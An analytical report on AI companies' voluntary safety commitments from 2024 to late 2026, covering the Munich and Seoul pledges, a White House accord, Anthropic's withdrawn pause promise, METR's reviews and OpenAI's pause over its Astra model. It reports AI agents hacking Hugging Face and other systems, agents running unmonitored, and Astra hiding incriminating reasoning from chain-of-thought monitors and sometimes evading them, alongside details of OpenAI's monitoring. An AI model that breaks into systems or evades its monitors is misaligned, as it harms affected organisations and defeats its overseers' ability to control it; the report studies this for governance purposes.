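In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight pledges, including to assess their models for election risks, detect and respond to deceptive content, and help educate voters. They also pledged to be open with the public about what they were doing. A signatory that reported nothing was therefore breaking one of its promises, so silence is stronger evidence against a company here than under the 2023 commitments.

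The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examines, a year later, what the signatories said they had done. They had three chances to report. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask about their progress, and 85 per cent gave him some information. In September they were invited to publish updates on the accord's website, and fewer than half did. In December the Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on democracy, wrote to all 27 companies and received 12 replies. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

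The companies may have answered Warner more often because a senator can hold hearings and propose laws. But even their replies to him covered only 75 per cent of the pledges on average, and the quality varied. Google described specific actions, including a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but didn't explain what they did about it.

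The Brennan Center assessed the companies generously. It took each company's best answer from the three occasions, accepted it without checking, and excused companies from pledges that weren't relevant to their business. For example, it didn't expect Arm, which designs computer processors, to have a policy on deceptive posts. Even so, it rated a large share of the pledges as only partly met. A stricter assessment would have been hard, because the accord set no common measures of progress and gave independent groups no way to audit the companies' claims.

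The elections don't show whether the accord worked. The Brennan Center knew of no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election, but nobody knows how much deceptive material there would have been without the accord. Some appeared anyway, including robocalls that imitated candidates' voices.

### The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included most of the large American developers and companies from several other countries, such as Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu. Their main promise, which was easier to check than anything in the 2023 commitments, was that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the risks the company considered intolerable. The company would not develop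 or release a model if no precaution could keep its risks below that level.

Most of the leading developers published their frameworks on time. Anthropic and OpenAI had issued theirs in 2023, before they were asked to at the Seoul summit, and Google published one a few days before the summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft followed around the deadline in February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready that month. It said it would finish the framework within three months, missed that date too, and published the final version in August.

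California's SB 53 has since turned the first half of this promise into law for the largest developers, so they can no longer quietly drop the idea, although they can still rewrite the contents. That supports the argument, which several people made to Transformer, that voluntary commitments are quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see a rule in action before making it compulsory. The second half of the promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous, is much more expensive to keep. SB 53 leaves that decision to the companies, and Anthropic has withdrawn its own promise to pause.

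### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest pact followed a series of incidents in which AI models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul ones, did not sign.

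The text fits on about a page. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't break into other systems.
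2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them either way.

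The new accord is in some ways better than the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them and allow the public to check them. The accord covers fewer companies, deals mostly with one subject and includes outside auditors, which the 2023 commitments lacked. But it is hardly more precise. It calls for "robust internal controls" without defining "robust". According to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as it intended.

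The public may learn no more about the results than before. The four layers report to a board committee, and none of them requires the company to publish anything. Rivals won't see the reports either, unless the company chooses to share them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators help because they tell each company what its competitor is doing. An auditor who reports only to a company's board can make that company safer, but gives competitors little reason to trust the company.

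Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. A company that broke it would risk bad publicity and perhaps the goodwill of an administration that is also a large customer. It could also face a deception case if it lied about complying, so falsely announcing that it had hired an auditor would be much riskier than hiring a lenient one.

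Supporters of the accord disagree about how much more there is to do. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done, and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start". Huang said the developers were "moving together as one" and saw no conflict between innovation and safety.

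That last claim is hard to reconcile with the reasons companies give for not slowing down. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that the pressure to race drives unsafe decisions. In his view, only legal liability, regulation and a change in that race can reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of developers' choices. The accord doesn't call for a slowdown, so that pressure remains. The accord could still catch dangerous behaviour during testing, which was the immediate problem in September.

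The second layer also depends on executives listening to their own staff. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team would have the same difficulty getting executives to listen unless the board committee backed it.

### The first deadlines

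The September accord had no dates. The White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and they agreed on a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates.

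| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on model safety |
| December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

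Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. It does, in the sense that outsiders can now tell whether a company is late, whereas with the 2023 commitments a company could always say it was still working on them.

The deadlines are less demanding than they look, though. A company has to hire its auditor by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline to finish. The auditor may also start before there is much to audit, because the minimum standards, which each company can set for itself, aren't due until a month later. The promise about the board is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January,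 so a company that tried and failed would still have kept its promise.

In early December 2026 none of these deadlines had passed, so it was too soon to say whether the six companies would comply. All six had sent representatives to the meeting and accepted dates they could have resisted, which is a modest sign of good faith. By January it should be easy to find out whether each company has hired an auditor, provided they name the auditors. If the companies keep the findings private, it will be much harder to judge whether the auditors have enough access and independence to find serious problems.

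## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause?

A company can also make a promise without waiting for its rivals or a government to join in. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. It promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had precautions strong enough to keep the risk acceptable, and to pause if they weren't ready. Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe if the others carried on.

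### How the promise worked

The policy was built on if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and it required stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about models at those levels.

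The rule would trigger a pause without anyone having to set a date. If a new model reached a threshold in March and the safeguards took until June, Anthropic would have to hold the model back for three months, however much business it lost. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

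The promise had an escape clause in a footnote to version 2.2. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and putting the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Otherwise, the promise applied regardless of what rivals did.

Anthropic also expected competitors to copy the policy, and thought that a model crossing a threshold might persuade governments to act. Even in 2023, it suspected that one company couldn't meet the highest levels alone, and it was counting on governments to be helping by the time those levels applied.

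### The revisions from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The table is based on the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was the current version when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

| Effective | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Original promise |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Replaces tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model is far enough from a threshold; full assessments every six months instead of three |
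| March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds thresholds for weapons and AI research; drops the promise to define each level's tests by the time Anthropic builds models at the level below |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Ends the unilateral promise to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.1 and 3.2 | Says Anthropic may pause in cases the policy doesn't cover; gives its oversight trust a say in external review |
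| May 2026 | 3.3 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report |

Some of the early changes made the policy stricter, such as a new threshold in 2024 for models that could speed up AI development, while others loosened it. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running would have triggered higher safeguards automatically. From version 2.0, it triggered only more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that its original threshold for this ability was too low to justify ASL-3.

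Anthropic kept the promise the one time it came into force. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time, although it wasn't certain the model had crossed the threshold. It built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with biological and chemical weapons. Earlier that month it had narrowed the security standard to exclude threats from insiders, on the grounds that misuse by many ordinary users was more likely than theft by a few employees. Anthropic reports that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost. It also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. The promise therefore changed what Anthropic did when it could comply at a reasonable cost, but it never required the company to pause.

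### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In the policy, Anthropic blames a collective action problem. The old version considered only the risk from Anthropic's own models, but the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused and others went ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine in February 2026 that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

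In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that holds back alone hurts itself and helps its rival. Anthropic goes further and claims that holding back alone would also hurt everyone else. For that to be true, rivals must not slow down when Anthropic does, and Anthropic's presence at the frontier must do more good through safety research and example than it does harm by intensifying the race. Neither is obvious. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals do slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy. Anthropic also earns money by continuing, which gives it an interest in believing that continuing is the responsible choice.

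Anthropic's other reasons are more practical. Its thresholds were vaguer than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish. Uncertain results were enough for Anthropic to add safeguards to its own models but gave it a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. Federal policy had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

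The highest safety levels might also have been impossible to reach. Anthropic cites a report in which the research institute RAND called protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community. A promise to pause until such protection exists could mean pausing for many years.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and has publicly defended the change, also argues that if finding a dangerous capability would halt the company, its staff are under pressure to find that the model doesn't have it. The evidence is ambiguous enough that they can do this without lying, by giving the model the benefit of the doubt. The same pressure affects the safeguards that an if-then commitment requires once a capability is found. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have kept the old policy by defining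 ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but says this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure and chose caution, which is some evidence against Karnofsky's argument. But caution required little sacrifice that time, and his argument is about cases in which it would be ruinous.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

The new policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Most apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles, with two years of normal progress happening in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in the computing power and efficiency behind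 a model, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Anthropic has struggled to define this threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined it as the point at which a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace seen between 2018 and 2024, into one. Since July, a steady pace of progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may continue without accelerating.

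Even with a definition, it's hard to tell when the threshold has been crossed. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model was speeding up research in line with existing trends. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier Anthropic had published a judgement that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner thinks both can be true, because the judgement was about a single model and the statement to investors was about the company's direction. The evaluator METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September and, though uncertain, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

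The appendix describes three situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The November announcement may satisfy the part of this condition about Anthropic's own models. The part about competitors is much harder to establish, because companies keep their unreleased models secret. Since the evidence has to be clear, Anthropic isn't bound by the promise if there is doubt. It therefore commits to waiting only when it is confident that it would keep its lead while waiting, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a developer would be careful anyway.

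The next situation is when competitors have strong safety measures. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their precautions and to delay its own models until it does. This resembles the trust dilemma, in which each company holds back if it believes the others will. But one careless competitor anywhere in the world would cancel the commitment. To verify the condition, Anthropic would have to know how well every serious rival, including those in China, guards its weights and monitors its models, and it promises only to make its "best efforts" to find out.

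The last situation, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", arises when a single competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. This situation is the easiest to verify, because a company that invents a better safeguard will often publish it. It also demands the least of Anthropic, which promises a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay.

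None of these commitments requires a pause if several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic gives this danger as its reason for changing the policy, and the old promise covered it unless the escape clause applied. In April, Anthropic added a sentence saying it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the appendix, but that leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time. The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to announce whether it thinks any of the three situations has arisen.

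### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics say that Anthropic's staff had presented the old rule as binding, and that people made career decisions because of it. Anyone who turned down other work to join Anthropic because they expected it to stop when things became dangerous can't recover the years they spent there.

Amodei's account of recruitment supports this complaint. He writes that Anthropic has hired many people who chose it for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Rivals then take more interest in the practice, which is part of what he calls the "race to the top". If safety promises attract staff and put pressure on competitors, Anthropic gained something from its promise to pause before withdrawing it.

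Anthropic answers that it always meant to revise the policy over time. Under the policy, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of investors that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic also announced the change and explained it. There is no known case in which the old rule required a pause and Anthropic refused.

Karnofsky's argument about pressure is also a reply to these critics, because a rule that stayed in place but distorted the evidence would have misled the same people for longer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, similarly argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adequate substitutes.

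The argument was still going on in October, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the new policy in a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed to contradict its stated mission. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied that the change was necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year, including its support for SB 53 and its strict biological safeguards. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely, accepts that these were sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

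Anthropic followed its own procedure, so it didn't break the policy. But it withdrew an assurance that others, including people it hired, had relied on, and it did so before keeping that assurance had required much sacrifice. A promise to pause can ease a race only if rivals expect the company to keep it even when doing so becomes a serious disadvantage. Rivals now have reason to doubt any such promise that a company can revise by itself.

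### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now publishes goals, risk reports and, in some cases, reviews by outsiders. The goals, listed in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will grade its progress in public and try not to lower a goal simply because it can't meet it. In February 2026, it gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the results of outside searches between April and September and, by its own assessment, met the goal on 6 October.

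Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the evidence about the company's models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. At least 200 employees receive the full version. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide.

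Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to doubt the value of Anthropic's reports, because they reveal much that the company did not have to disclose. The August 2026 report described, among other things, an instance in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

Anthropic must arrange a full external review if a report covers a highly capable model and so much has been removed from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. It must also arrange a review of all or part of a report, in public or in private, if the trust asks for one. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and the people doing the review may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. They see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential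 information. But a critical review doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything. The new policy requires Anthropic to describe missing safeguards, which were supposed to stop a model under the old policy.

### What METR found

METR has reviewed some of these reports even though the policy didn't yet require it. In May 2026, it found that the conclusion of the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, from February, was inadequately supported (METR, 2026). It then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. This was a modest success for outside review, because METR's criticism included a way to improve the argument.

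METR's October review was a harder test. It covered the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued there that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe was "low" rather than "very low", as it had previously said, because it had become less certain after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

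In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

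The models' limited ability is a poor thing to rely on for safety, because Anthropic is working to make them more capable. If METR is right, the risk could rise with the next models unless the safeguards improve faster than the models do. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about three weeks after the review, and the new policy did not require it to answer METR's criticisms first. The old policy might not have stopped the release either, since Anthropic had never fully defined the higher safety levels.

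Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects future reviews to have different terms.

In November METR published a deeper investigation, for which Anthropic had shared extensive private data about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found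 most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Competition was Anthropic's reason for giving up the promise to pause, and here it also limits the openness that was supposed to replace that promise.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a building with employees of AI developers. Its published criticisms show that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but they don't answer the point about authority. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the difficulty is more basic, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise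 enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. A more independent auditor would face the same difficulty.

### Holding back without a promise

Anthropic has shown restraint since it withdrew the promise. After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, to work on safety. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

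Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The November pause is much narrower. It applies to general release, so it doesn't in itself prevent Anthropic from training stronger models or using them in its own research, where the threshold for automated research matters most. It does show that a company can hold back without a rule forcing it to. But Anthropic chose when to start this pause and can choose when to end it, whereas under the 2023 policy a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready.

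## Why did OpenAI pause training in 2026, and what did it cost?

In August 2026, OpenAI first had a model that might be dangerous enough to trigger its written promise to stop, which was still in place. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. A few weeks earlier, its models had broken into other companies' systems. Both the promise and this embarrassing accident had some effect on the decision, though the accident explains the two-week pause better.

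### What the Preparedness Framework required

OpenAI first published its safety framework in December 2023. The version in force in August 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

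Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A "High" model would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of danger with "no ready precedent", and OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

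Press accounts differ on what OpenAI had to do at that point. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had committed to pausing development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described a duty to slow development until the right safeguards were ready. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development", not just slow it, until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes those standards itself, and the halt ends once it has specified them. The safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether they do, and the company's leaders decide.

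In 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet written its standards for Critical models. It said it had no such models and expected to update its Preparedness Framework before it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, noted that the company hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical models and judged that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

The framework also has an escape clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first "rigorously confirm" the rival's release and lack of safeguards, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but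 how far it can lower its standards still depends on the rival's safeguards. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in any of its four statements about Astra, the model in question, between 7 August and 3 September.

### From the Hugging Face incident to the release of Astra

The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into four other services, according to Forlini. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. In the first week of August, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

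Astra had taken no part in the hack, but its test results gave OpenAI a second reason for concern that same week.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that Astra has Critical cyber abilities, and pauses work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 14 August | Anthropic says it doesn't need to pause |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause and says its largest run is still on hold |
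| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a second pause |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it will not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs and product work continued. The run on hold was a much larger reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra.

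OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause only for activities that fell short of the new security rules. Some training and testing of Astra met them, so OpenAI never halted all development of the model. The company can defend this under the framework. On 7 August it had not concluded that Astra was Critical, and by the time it did, on 1 September, it had defined and applied the stricter rules. A critic could reply that OpenAI was still writing those rules while it developed a model it suspected was Critical, which the promise to halt was supposed to prevent.

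The suspicion proved correct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, during expert tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

### What the pause cost

OpenAI has not given a total for what the pause cost. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the only precise figure in it is for monitoring.

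Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, uses tools. It also covers all of Astra's other uses of tools inside the company. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

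OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The effect on the company's total computing bill is smaller. If the monitored work made up a quarter of that bill, for example, the total would rise by 5 per cent. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its computing is monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring. When Astra came out, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use of the model, also at "significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

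The money may buy less protection as models improve. Much of the monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

Forlini also reports that outside experts estimate OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. That was a cost of the accident, and OpenAI would have had to pay it even if it had not paused training.

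The lost time is easier to measure. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause would affect later models. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after saying it was on hold, but hasn't said when the hold began.

Customers lost some convenience, because OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. There is little sign that OpenAI fell behind its competitors. Patience (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model came top in most of OpenAI's own comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI chose those comparisons, but a company that had fallen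 badly behind would have struggled to find so many favourable ones.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have suffered the way a lone cautious developer does in the simple two-developer game. It paused while Anthropic publicly declined to, and soon afterwards it released a model that could compete with the best. But the pause was short and partial, and Astra was already close to release. A six-month halt to all training would be a much better test of how much restraint harms a developer, and no frontier developer has tried one.

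The pause may have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused.

### How rivals responded

Anthropic published a 186-page report on its safeguards four days before OpenAI's announcement. The company said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed those safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause.

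Anthropic soon changed its position, at least in part. By 1 September, Kahn (2026) had reported that the company had temporarily paused some training. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and stopped non-essential training.

Anthropic had its own reasons to slow down. It had found that its models, like OpenAI's, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and the newspaper presents the changes as its response to those incidents. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, one company's unilateral restraint can lead a rival to slow down, but these two companies had the same problem and would probably have slowed down at about the same time even if neither had been watching the other.

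Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. She argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard, instead of agreeing on a fixed delay. Freedman thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate, but said its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is behaving as intended.

### Did the rule work, or did the accident force OpenAI's hand?

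OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described them as part of a general tightening of standards as models improved. By contrast, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) presented the pause as a consequence of the escape.

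The dates support Heath's account of the two-week pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places OpenAI's first halt in July, after it disclosed the hack. The company didn't reach its conclusion about Astra until the night of 6 August and had never classed an earlier model as Critical, so the framework's promise to halt didn't yet apply. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure.

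The framework had more influence from 7 August. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold long before it had a valuable product that might cross it, and it restricted work on Astra and told the public while it was still unsure. It also voluntarily informed the White House. Without the framework, OpenAI could have treated Astra's hacking ability as an ordinary test result. But it made these decisions during a scandal about its models hacking other companies, and nobody can say whether it would have been as careful without the scandal.

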